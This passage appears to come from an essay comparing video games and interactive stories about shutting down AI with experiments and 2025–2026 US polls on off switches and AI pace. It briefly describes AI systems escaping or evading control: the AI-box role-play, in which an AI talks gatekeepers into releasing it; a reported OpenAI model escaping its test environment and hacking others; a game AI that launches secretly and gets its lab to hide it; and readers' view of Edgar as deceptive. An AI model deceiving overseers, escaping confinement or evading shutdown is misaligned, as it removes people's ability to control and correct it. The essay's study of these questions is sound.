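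Staying in a chat takes only a few minutes, and leaving does nothing to the chatbot, so this is weak evidence of how many people would spare an AI. It does show that people may stay for reasons other than pity. The researchers asked participants how curious they were about what the chatbot would say next, and curiosity was also a motive for two of the people who left Nao on. Games probably strengthen this curiosity, because a player who shuts the AI down early may miss the rest of the story.

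At least one real model has been the subject of a large public dispute. OpenAI announced in January 2026 that on 13 February it would retire GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model that critics had called sycophantic. Fortune (2026) reported that users were in revolt, partly because they found its successor cold, and that an earlier protest had saved the model. OpenAI said that 0.1 per cent of ChatGPT users still used it every day, which could be about 100,000 people.

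That is the total number of users, and nobody knows how many of them objected. Those who did were losing a service they liked, and most had no reason to think the model was a threat. The decision to shut it down also belonged to the company rather than to them. The dispute shows that people can become attached enough to an AI to campaign against its shutdown, a possibility that few of the games about running an AI company include.

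### The AI-box role-play

In Yudkowsky's AI-box role-play, the precedent for *Ctrl Alt Deal*, the precaution is already in place, and the gatekeeper only has to keep refusing to let the AI out. Yudkowsky played the AI and reported persuading some gatekeepers to release him, but he kept the conversations secret.

If his report is accurate, even one such session disproves the claim that a person who has resolved to keep an AI confined will always succeed. The sessions can't show how often people would fail, because there were only a handful of them. If three gatekeepers in five gave in, the true rate could be anywhere from about 15 to 95 per cent. The gatekeepers were volunteers who already knew of the argument. Some had money at stake, but none was deciding whether to release a real AI.

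The bigger problem is that the transcripts are secret, so nobody can tell whether a gatekeeper was convinced that release was right, got tired, or was won over by an argument about the role-play itself. Each would call for a different safeguard. Other people who repeat the exercise can't check whether they are doing what Yudkowsky did.

### Who finishes *Project Basilisk*

*Project Basilisk* has far more participants than any of these experiments, but its figures show only whether they kept playing, not what they chose. The player runs a lab that must reach AGI before its competitors. Doing everything properly makes this hard, so the player is tempted to cut safety work, use data of doubtful origin, or ignore warning signs to keep investors confident. The maker intended these decisions to convey the game's message.

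Most players of the early version never reached the choice about the failsafe. By the maker's count, nearly two thirds left within five minutes, and under 1 per cent finished the 80-minute game within a day. Nearly half of the players who dropped out had clicked around, become confused and given up, so their leaving doesn't show that they objected to being lectured about AI. Players also stayed much longer if they came from websites whose visitors liked unusual games.

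Most players took the tutorial that the maker added later, and they finished the game four times as often as the others. The tutorial may not have caused the difference, because players chose whether to take it. A very large number still left before reading the first message, so they could neither take the tutorial nor finish the game.

This alone can produce the whole effect, even if the tutorial is useless. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 visitors, 300 close the page before the first message. Of the other 700, 600 take the tutorial and 100 skip it, and 4 per cent of each group finish.

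| Visitors | Number | Finish the game | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the tutorial | 600 | 24 | 4 per cent |
| Skip the tutorial but stay | 100 | 4 | 4 per cent |
| Leave before the first message | 300 | 0 | 0 |
| Everyone who doesn't take the tutorial | 400 | 4 | 1 per cent |

People who take the tutorial finish at four times the rate of people who don't, even though the tutorial has helped nobody. Among those who stay, differences in keenness would produce a similar gap.

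To find out whether the tutorial works, the maker could offer it to a random half of new visitors and compare the two halves, including people who leave at once. In the imaginary case, 2.8 per cent of each half would finish. Comparing the versions from before and after the tutorial was added is less reliable, because the audience may also have changed.

The players who post opinions are an even smaller and more select group. The page for monocular's *Project Basilisk* shows an average of 4.4 out of 5 stars from ten ratings. On other sites, the game had first received a flood of one-star ratings and later split players between those who loved it and those who hated it. One commenter on the page, a computer engineer who works with AI, kept recognising their own work in the game, at first with excitement and towards the end with alarm. Another wanted nothing to do with the game because they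 felt incremental games are supposed to be relaxing.

The engineer's comment suggests that the maker's method can work on someone, but it doesn't show whether the engineer changed anything at work afterward. Other comments are about bankruptcy, which gives players bonuses on their next attempt. One player hadn't known this and kept restarting just before going bankrupt. Another advised treating bankruptcy as a feature. Players who know about the bonuses have less reason to fear a reckless decision, so their choices are a poor guide to how much risk they would take with a company they could lose only once.

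### Opposite lessons from Edgar

In a 2024 browser story, somebody has asked an AI called Edgar to build a Dyson swarm, a cloud of solar collectors around the sun. Edgar simulates the project and reports that it can finish in 54 days, but that it will take metal from every source, including living things. The instructions become more careful, but each new simulation goes wrong in some other way. The reader's one real decision comes at the end, and it is whether the project goes ahead. Everyone dies if it does, and otherwise the main character turns to reversing climate change.

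People who discussed the story online disagreed completely about what it meant:

- One thought the moral was never to use technology for anything, and found it offensive that the story hardly tried to justify this.
- Another answered that the story wasn't against AI at all, but showed that alignment is tricky and calls for great care.
- Others took it as a joke about clients who change their minds after the work is done, or as a lesson in giving chatbots precise instructions.
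- One argued that alignment was beside the point, because the danger lay in giving anyone so much power.

Readers also disagreed about Edgar. In the simulations, Edgar predicts that people will object to the deaths and cancel the project, so it evidently knows what they want. Several readers concluded that it was hostile and that no wording would have made the project safe. On that reading, the story is about deception, and the long series of improved instructions is a trap. A reader who thinks Edgar is merely literal-minded will conclude instead that the right wording would have been enough.

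Some readers found the final decision too narrow. One wanted to cut Edgar off from everything else, and said they would have chosen to destroy Edgar if the story had asked. Another doubted that refusing would achieve anything, since someone else might give Edgar worse instructions. Two readers could therefore both reject the project, one because they think Edgar is dangerous and the other because the story offers nothing better, and a count of endings would not show the difference.

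The discussion can't show how common each opinion was. Commenters were self-selected, and many had given up before the decision because the text appeared slowly or the page overloaded their computers. But the discussion is good evidence that a designer can't rely on players to find the intended moral, even in a story with a single choice.

### What a count of endings would show

Many gaming platforms publish the share of players who have earned each achievement, a badge for reaching some point in a game. If a game awards a different badge for each ending, these figures might suggest how often players choose to shut the AI down, though they would need careful interpretation. No such figures seem to be public for the shutdown choices in *Deus Ex*, *Mass Effect 3* or *SOMA*.

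Players can load a saved game and see another ending, and the badges don't record which ending they chose first. Suppose 1,000 people finish a game with two endings, and at first 700 shut the AI down and 300 let it run. Half of each group then go back for the other ending. Now 850 people have the shutdown badge and 650 have the other, so the lead has shrunk from 40 percentage points to 20. If the platform also counts 3,000 people who started the game but never finished it, the published figures will be about 21 and 16 per cent.

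A developer could avoid this by recording only each player's first decision and how long it took, but still wouldn't know the player's reasons. In *Mass Effect 3*, for instance, someone might spare the Reapers to save the geth, without trusting the Reapers.

### Whether playing changes anyone's mind

No published controlled study appears to have tested whether playing one of these games changes what people know about AI risk or how much they worry about it. The *Intelligence Rising* surveys would be a start, once published, but comparing answers before and after a session can't separate the effect of the game from the effect of spending four hours with people who talk about AI.

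A proper test would randomly assign people to play the game, read an article with the same content, or play something unrelated. It would measure knowledge separately from worry, because a game could easily frighten people without teaching them anything. Some questions should cover points where the game is wrong. A player of the Cambridge mod may learn about the race to build superintelligence but also become convinced that enough safety centres will always prevent a disaster.

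Researchers could use the robot experiments to test behaviour as well as opinions. Őrsi and colleagues suspect that people who know more about how robots work are less likely to think that a robot means what it says. They propose education as a remedy for the discomfort that made some participants comply, but they haven't tested this. A researcher could have half the participants play a game in which an AI pleads dishonestly for its life, give the others an unrelated game, and then ask everyone to switch off a robot that objects.

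If 30 per cent of people normally leave the robot on and the game cut this to 15, the researcher would need about 120 people in each group to have a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference. That is more than twice as many as in the largest robot experiment described here. The researcher would also have to repeat the test some months later with people who hadn't yet met the robot, because the effect of an afternoon's play may not last.

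## What the games show about public intuitions

Even if these games change nobody's mind, they might be evidence of what people already believed. One could argue that designers build in beliefs about AI that they expect players to share, since a game that contradicts common sense confuses people, and that a game's success shows players do share them. Players' choices about whether to stop the AI would also express their beliefs. Someone who studied enough games could then learn what the public thinks about superintelligent AI without conducting a survey.

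### Campaigners, fun and curiosity

Some designers put a belief into a game because they expect players not to hold it. The person who proposed a game on an online forum wanted to raise the public's estimate of the chance of catastrophe, so they must have thought it was too low. The Cambridge mod includes an invention called "Orthogonality Thesis", which few buyers of *Civilization V* would have expected. A game like this is good evidence of what AI safety researchers believe, but not of what its players believed when they downloaded it.

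Many of the games start with AI that threatens people by itself. Engagious (2026), which studied reactions to messages about AI risk, recommends that campaigners introduce this idea later. Its recommended story begins with present troubles, such as lost jobs, data centres and harm to children, and then describes the OpenAI model that escaped its test environment and hacked others. Future dangers come next, first from people who use AI to cause catastrophes or gain control over others, and then from AI that acts alone. The story ends with demands, including a company "kill switch". If Engagious has judged its audience correctly, the games' designers begin with an idea that many people have to be led to. But a message test measures what persuades people, which may differ from what they already think.

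The comedy *Artificial Superintelligence* is better evidence of public intuitions. It opens with an AI destroying humanity, and the joke works only if players recognise the situation at once. But players can recognise an idea without believing it, just as they can know that garlic repels vampires without believing in vampires.

A game's success is very weak evidence that its players share the belief it is based on. Suppose that a game has a 12 per cent chance of becoming a hit if players share its belief and a 10 per cent chance if they reject it, because fun matters far more than belief. Someone who starts out undecided about whether players share the belief, and learns that the game was a hit, should raise the probability from 50 per cent to about 55. These numbers are invented, but *Universal Paperclips* suggests that the gap is small, because it became a hit in a genre that keeps people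 clicking whatever the subject.

Players' choices are also hard to interpret. A player may let the AI run because they are curious, want to collect every ending, or score points for it. Some *Intelligence Rising* teams turned down a delay even though many players had spoken about the danger, so turning it down doesn't necessarily mean they thought their launch was safe.

Polls have the opposite weakness, because a respondent gives up nothing by asking for delay. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports a YouGov survey of 2,051 US adults from 16–18 September 2026. Respondents wanted to slow AI down, but most also thought the United States must develop it faster than China. A game can force a choice by making players spend the next turn on either safety or speed, and the *Intelligence Rising* teams chose speed.

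Despite these objections, a game at least shows which ideas its designer thought players would follow without a long explanation. Those ideas are therefore worth looking for in the polls, where people give their opinions directly.

### Five common intuitions

Five ideas recur in the games, and for each of them at least one game does something different.

| Intuition | A game that contains it | A game that departs from it |
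|---|---|---|
| The danger comes from one AI | *Artificial Superintelligence*: the company's single machine destroys the world | *Intelligence Rising*: several teams may each launch a system, and one unsafe system is enough |
| The AI shows warning signs | wyattchou's browser story: the technician notices the AI questioning its commands | The AI Launch Game: a program can launch in secret and get its laboratory to hide it |
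| Someone has the authority to stop it | *AI Guardians*: pulling the switch is part of the player's job | *Universal Paperclips*: the supervisors can withhold trust but have no known way to take it back |
| Stopping it works | *Deus Ex*: destroying the communications hub ends the AI's bid for power | *Horizon Zero Dawn*: the override only seems to destroy HADES |
| Haste causes disaster | *The Choice Before Us*: everyone loses if the player builds too fast and neglects safety | *Heart of the Machine*: catastrophes arrive on a timer, however slowly the AI grows |

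All five ideas are convenient for a designer, whatever the public thinks. A single antagonist takes less work to write than twenty. Players need signs to react to and the power to act on them, and they want to see that their actions had an effect. The temptation to hurry gives them a real decision to make. So an idea may be common in games only because it makes them easier to design or more enjoyable.

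The choice of games also makes the idea that someone can stop an AI look common, because this group includes only games with an actual or possible failsafe. A survey of all games with robots might turn up far more in which shooting is the only remedy.

### What pollsters asked

Pollsters asked about several of these ideas in 2025 and 2026. The surveys in the table are all from the United States, although the games also come from Britain, Malaysia and elsewhere.

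*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 5,119 members of Pew Research Center's standing panel, and the results represent the whole adult population. The questions were about AI in general. Pew Research Center (2026) published the wording and full percentages on trust in companies in the survey's topline, or summary of results.

The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) is closer to the subject of the games. The institute has a stake in the result, because it organised a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* reports the statement and discloses that the institute donates to Transformer's publisher.

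Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) describes how the polling firm carried out the survey. Before answering, respondents read a definition of superhuman AI. They also read that many researchers think it could follow expert-level AI within months or even weeks, and that supporters promise enormous benefits while critics warn of extreme risks. Someone who had never considered the subject was therefore reacting partly to what they had just read. Games are a little like this, because they also have to explain their AI before the player decides anything.

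The question about an off switch comes from the AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026). The institute recruited likely voters through opt-in web panels, whose members volunteer to take surveys, and weighted the answers to match the electorate. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) covers who should be able to block a risky system.

The newest figures are from autumn 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into the company Hugging Face. *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026) offered people four opinions about the pace of AI. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports a later Bryson Gillette survey, which defined superintelligent AI as smarter than humans at nearly everything. *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) covers a survey by the Associated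 Press and the research centre NORC.

| Source and date | US sample | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, 29 September–5 October 2025 | 2,000 adults | How superhuman AI should be developed | Never, 30 per cent; only once confirmed safe and controllable, 34; as quickly as possible, 5 |
| Gottfried and colleagues, 17–23 February 2026 | 5,119 adults | Whether AI is advancing too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace | Too quickly, 63 per cent; right pace, 19; too slowly, 2; not sure, 16 |
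| Pew Research Center, same survey | 5,119 adults | Confidence in US companies "to develop and use artificial intelligence (AI) responsibly" | A great deal or quite a bit, 8 per cent; some, 25; not too much or none, 59 |
| AI Policy Institute, 10–11 June 2026 | 1,007 likely voters | "There should be a guaranteed 'off switch' for the most powerful AI systems" | Agree, 86 per cent; disagree, 6; not sure, 9 |
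| AI Policy Institute, same survey | 1,007 likely voters | Companies should not build AI "smarter than humans until they can demonstrate they can control them" | Agree, 82 per cent; disagree, 8; not sure, 10 |
| Verasight, 18–19 June 2026 | 1,690 adults | Whether the federal government should have authority to block the release of a system found to pose a risk | In favour, 80 per cent |
| Mousicos, on a survey from the end of September 2026 | 1,000 registered voters | Whether companies should build superintelligent AI, and how much control humans would keep | Opposed, 58 per cent; little or no control, 61 |
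| Quinnipiac University Poll, published 30 September 2026 | Adults nationwide | What US companies should do about the pace of AI | Stop until safety can be evaluated, 30 per cent; slow down, 47 |
| Los Angeles Times, published 8 October 2026 | Adults nationwide | Whether AI is developing too fast, too slowly or about right | Too fast, 64 per cent; about right, 27; too slow, 8 |

### Agreement about haste

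The games match the polls most closely on how fast to build AI. Pew and the Associated Press asked similar questions eight months apart and got nearly the same answer. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports a Fox News poll of registered voters from December 2025, in which 8 in 10 preferred a careful approach and 2 in 10 wanted to advance rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China. The designer of *The Choice Before Us* could safely have assumed that players would believe its rule about building too fast.

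But people who say AI is moving too fast may be thinking of dangers other than human extinction, the usual penalty for haste in the games. Ron Theusch, a truck driver from Minnesota quoted in the Los Angeles Times, was most worried about losing his job to self-driving trucks. An October 2026 poll by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos, reported in The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, asked about several dangers separately. It found that 73 per cent of respondents saw a high risk of AI hacking secure systems, 65 per cent of many jobs disappearing, and 33 per cent of human extinction.

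A Quinnipiac University poll got a much higher figure, with 73 per cent very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. The two results are compatible, because someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5 per cent may well be very concerned without calling the risk high. A full counter in the Cambridge mod always ends in disaster, and the ABC question is the better guide to how many people think a similar outcome is likely.

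Support for stopping altogether depends on the alternative. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) describes three forced choices put to the same respondents. They preferred a temporary ban on AI more powerful than today's to no regulation by 63 per cent to 17, but they preferred mandatory safety standards to the ban by 66 to 21. They also preferred standards to no regulation, by 78 to 8.

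In September 2026, the polling firm Data for Progress asked more than 1,300 likely voters about a bill to pause advanced AI and permanently prohibit superintelligence. According to Common Dreams, 68 per cent supported it and 25 per cent opposed it. The voters were not asked to choose between the bill and a milder proposal. In the CBS News poll from the same month, very few people wanted to stop AI completely.

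Like the question about a ban or no regulation, a game that offers only "build it" and "refuse" has no middle option. It would probably attract many more refusals than a game that also offers a failsafe, even if the players of both had the same opinions. Few of the games let players refuse, although 30 per cent of the Future of Life Institute sample thought superhuman AI should never be developed. Those people would have to play most of the games against their judgement.

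People can also have misgivings about a technology and still expect it to help. The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026) reports that 59.4 per cent of Americans at least somewhat agreed that using AI in science and technology would "cross boundaries that should not be crossed", but more of them expected it to make the average person's life better (45.4 per cent) than worse (34.9 per cent).

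### Wanting a switch and expecting it to work

The 86 per cent who want a guaranteed off switch may not have the confidence in switches that the games reflect. They were asked whether there should be one, and the word "guaranteed" removed the main doubt about it, which is whether it would work.

The later Bryson Gillette survey suggests that many people have that doubt. Mousicos reports that 61 per cent thought humans would keep little or no control over a superintelligent AI. If a single group of people had given both answers, at least 47 per cent of them (86 + 61 − 100) would want an off switch and also expect to have little or no control. This is only a rough indication, because the samples and definitions differed. The two opinions are consistent, since people who doubt that they could control an AI have more reason to demand a switch.

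Voters who agreed with the statement may also have had different kinds of off switch in mind. The AI Policy Institute says its question specified no mechanism, and it lists several that researchers discuss. Governments could restrict access to the chips that run the AI. A company could cut off users' access to the model or limit what it can do. Failing that, someone could cut the power or the network connection to the data centre, which is closest to what games show.

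The question also mentioned no drawback to the switch, so the 86 per cent figure doesn't measure how many people would install one with drawbacks, like the failsafe in the race against one rival. Quinnipiac University Poll did mention a drawback when it asked about independent safety standards for AI companies, and 86 per cent supported them even if they slowed development. Nobody in these polls had to say how much delay they would accept, or whether they would still want the switch if China finished first.

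Many people also didn't know how a switch might fail. In the autumn of 2025, according to Bryson Gillette, just under half of US adults could accurately assess whether AI can deceive humans, and fewer could accurately assess whether it can act to prevent its own shutdown. Among people who scored well on the full set of knowledge questions, 77 per cent called the prospect of AI becoming impossible to control a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, against 52 per cent of those with low scores. This doesn't prove that knowledge causes worry, since the high scorers were also older and better educated. The results do suggest that a game with a perfect switch would leave many players' misunderstanding in place.

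Age complicates any comparison between players and voters. In the AI Policy Institute survey, 74 per cent of voters aged 18 to 34 wanted the off switch, 12 points below the overall figure. They were also the least concerned age group. But Gottfried and colleagues found that 48 per cent of adults under 30 expected AI to have a negative effect on society, compared with 37 per cent of those aged 50 and over. The questions differ, and the first survey used an opt-in panel, so even if most players were young, it isn't clear how they would differ from the public.

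### The people around the machine

The games and the polls differ most on the source of the danger. In a Quinnipiac University poll, 52 per cent of respondents said they worried more about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33 per cent said they worried more about AI agents acting on their own. CBS News reports the same order. In most of the games, the machine is the danger and the people around it are at worst careless or greedy, so a game like *Universal Paperclips* doesn't reflect the more common fear. *Intelligence Rising* is an exception, since its teams can use AI for propaganda, hacking and war.

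None of these pollsters asked whether the danger would come from one AI or several. Bryson Gillette came closest in 2025, when it asked about possible reasons not to develop expert-level AI. 63 per cent of respondents thought AI systems coordinating with one another and excluding humans was a good reason, and 64 per cent thought the same of systems pursuing their goals in harmful ways. So respondents were about as receptive to a threat from many AIs, which games seldom represent, as to the more familiar one.

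People want somebody to be able to stop an AI but don't trust the likely candidates. When Verasight asked who should have the final say in a disagreement about safety, 49 per cent chose the government and 16 per cent the companies. Yet Gottfried and colleagues found that 67 per cent had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively. Trust in companies is also low, with Gallup (2026) reporting that 27 per cent of Americans trust businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly.

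Players of *AI CEO* and *Project Basilisk* play a company's chief executive. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 74 per cent of respondents had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. People who feel this way can still play the role comfortably, because they know their own intentions and trust themselves. They may be appalled at the idea of a real executive making the same decision, so the role's popularity is not evidence that people want companies to make it.

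These surveys don't cover whether a dangerous AI would give any warning, whether a switch would still work if the AI tried to interfere, or what people would give up to use one. Game designers have to settle these questions before they can write the rules, so the games would be a good source of questions for the next survey.

### Stories, news and the fear of AI

When Theusch, the truck driver, talked to the reporter about AI, he brought up "a movie called 'Terminator,'" in which robots come back and kill everybody. He thought people could relate to it. One man's remark can't show whether films made Americans afraid of AI or only gave them a familiar way to talk about it.

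Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal examined 300 works of fiction and non-fiction for *Hopes and fears for intelligent machines in fiction and reality* (2019). They identified four hopes, each of which turns into a corresponding fear when people lose control. The hope for much longer lives is paired with the fear of losing our humanity, freedom from work with becoming obsolete, machines that gratify our desires with growing apart from one another, and power over others with the machines rising up.

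Games with a failsafe are mostly about an AI uprising, but the ABC poll suggests that more people worry about obsolescence. About twice as many respondents saw a high risk of widespread job losses as saw a high risk of extinction. If people took their fears mainly from stories about killer machines, extinction should have ranked higher. This is weak evidence, because people can find extinction more frightening than job losses and still think it less likely.

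Cave and Dihal, with Kate Coughlan, surveyed the British public about the same hopes and fears in *Scary Robots* (2019). Respondents were most familiar with stories about automation, followed by stories about AI becoming more powerful than people. They felt they had no influence over how AI developed. Theusch said much the same seven years later, in another country. Most of the games give players the influence over AI that these people believe they lack, which may be part of the appeal.

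Stories and opinions could match because stories shape opinions, because writers draw on fears that are already common, or because both follow the news. Changes in opinion over time help a little to distinguish these explanations. According to Gallup, trust in businesses' use of AI improved for two years and then slipped from 31 per cent in 2025 to 27 per cent in 2026. *The Terminator* came out in 1984, so it can't explain a rise and a fall within three years. It could still affect what people picture when they hear that an AI has escaped from a laboratory.

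General concern about AI moved less. Pew Research Center (2026) reports that 50 per cent of US adults were more concerned than excited in June 2025 and 52 per cent were a year later, a change small enough to be chance. The later survey ended in June, before the attack on Hugging Face, so it can't show whether real events move opinion more than fiction does. Comparing players of these games with non-players wouldn't show this either, because people who already worry about AI may be more likely to play them.
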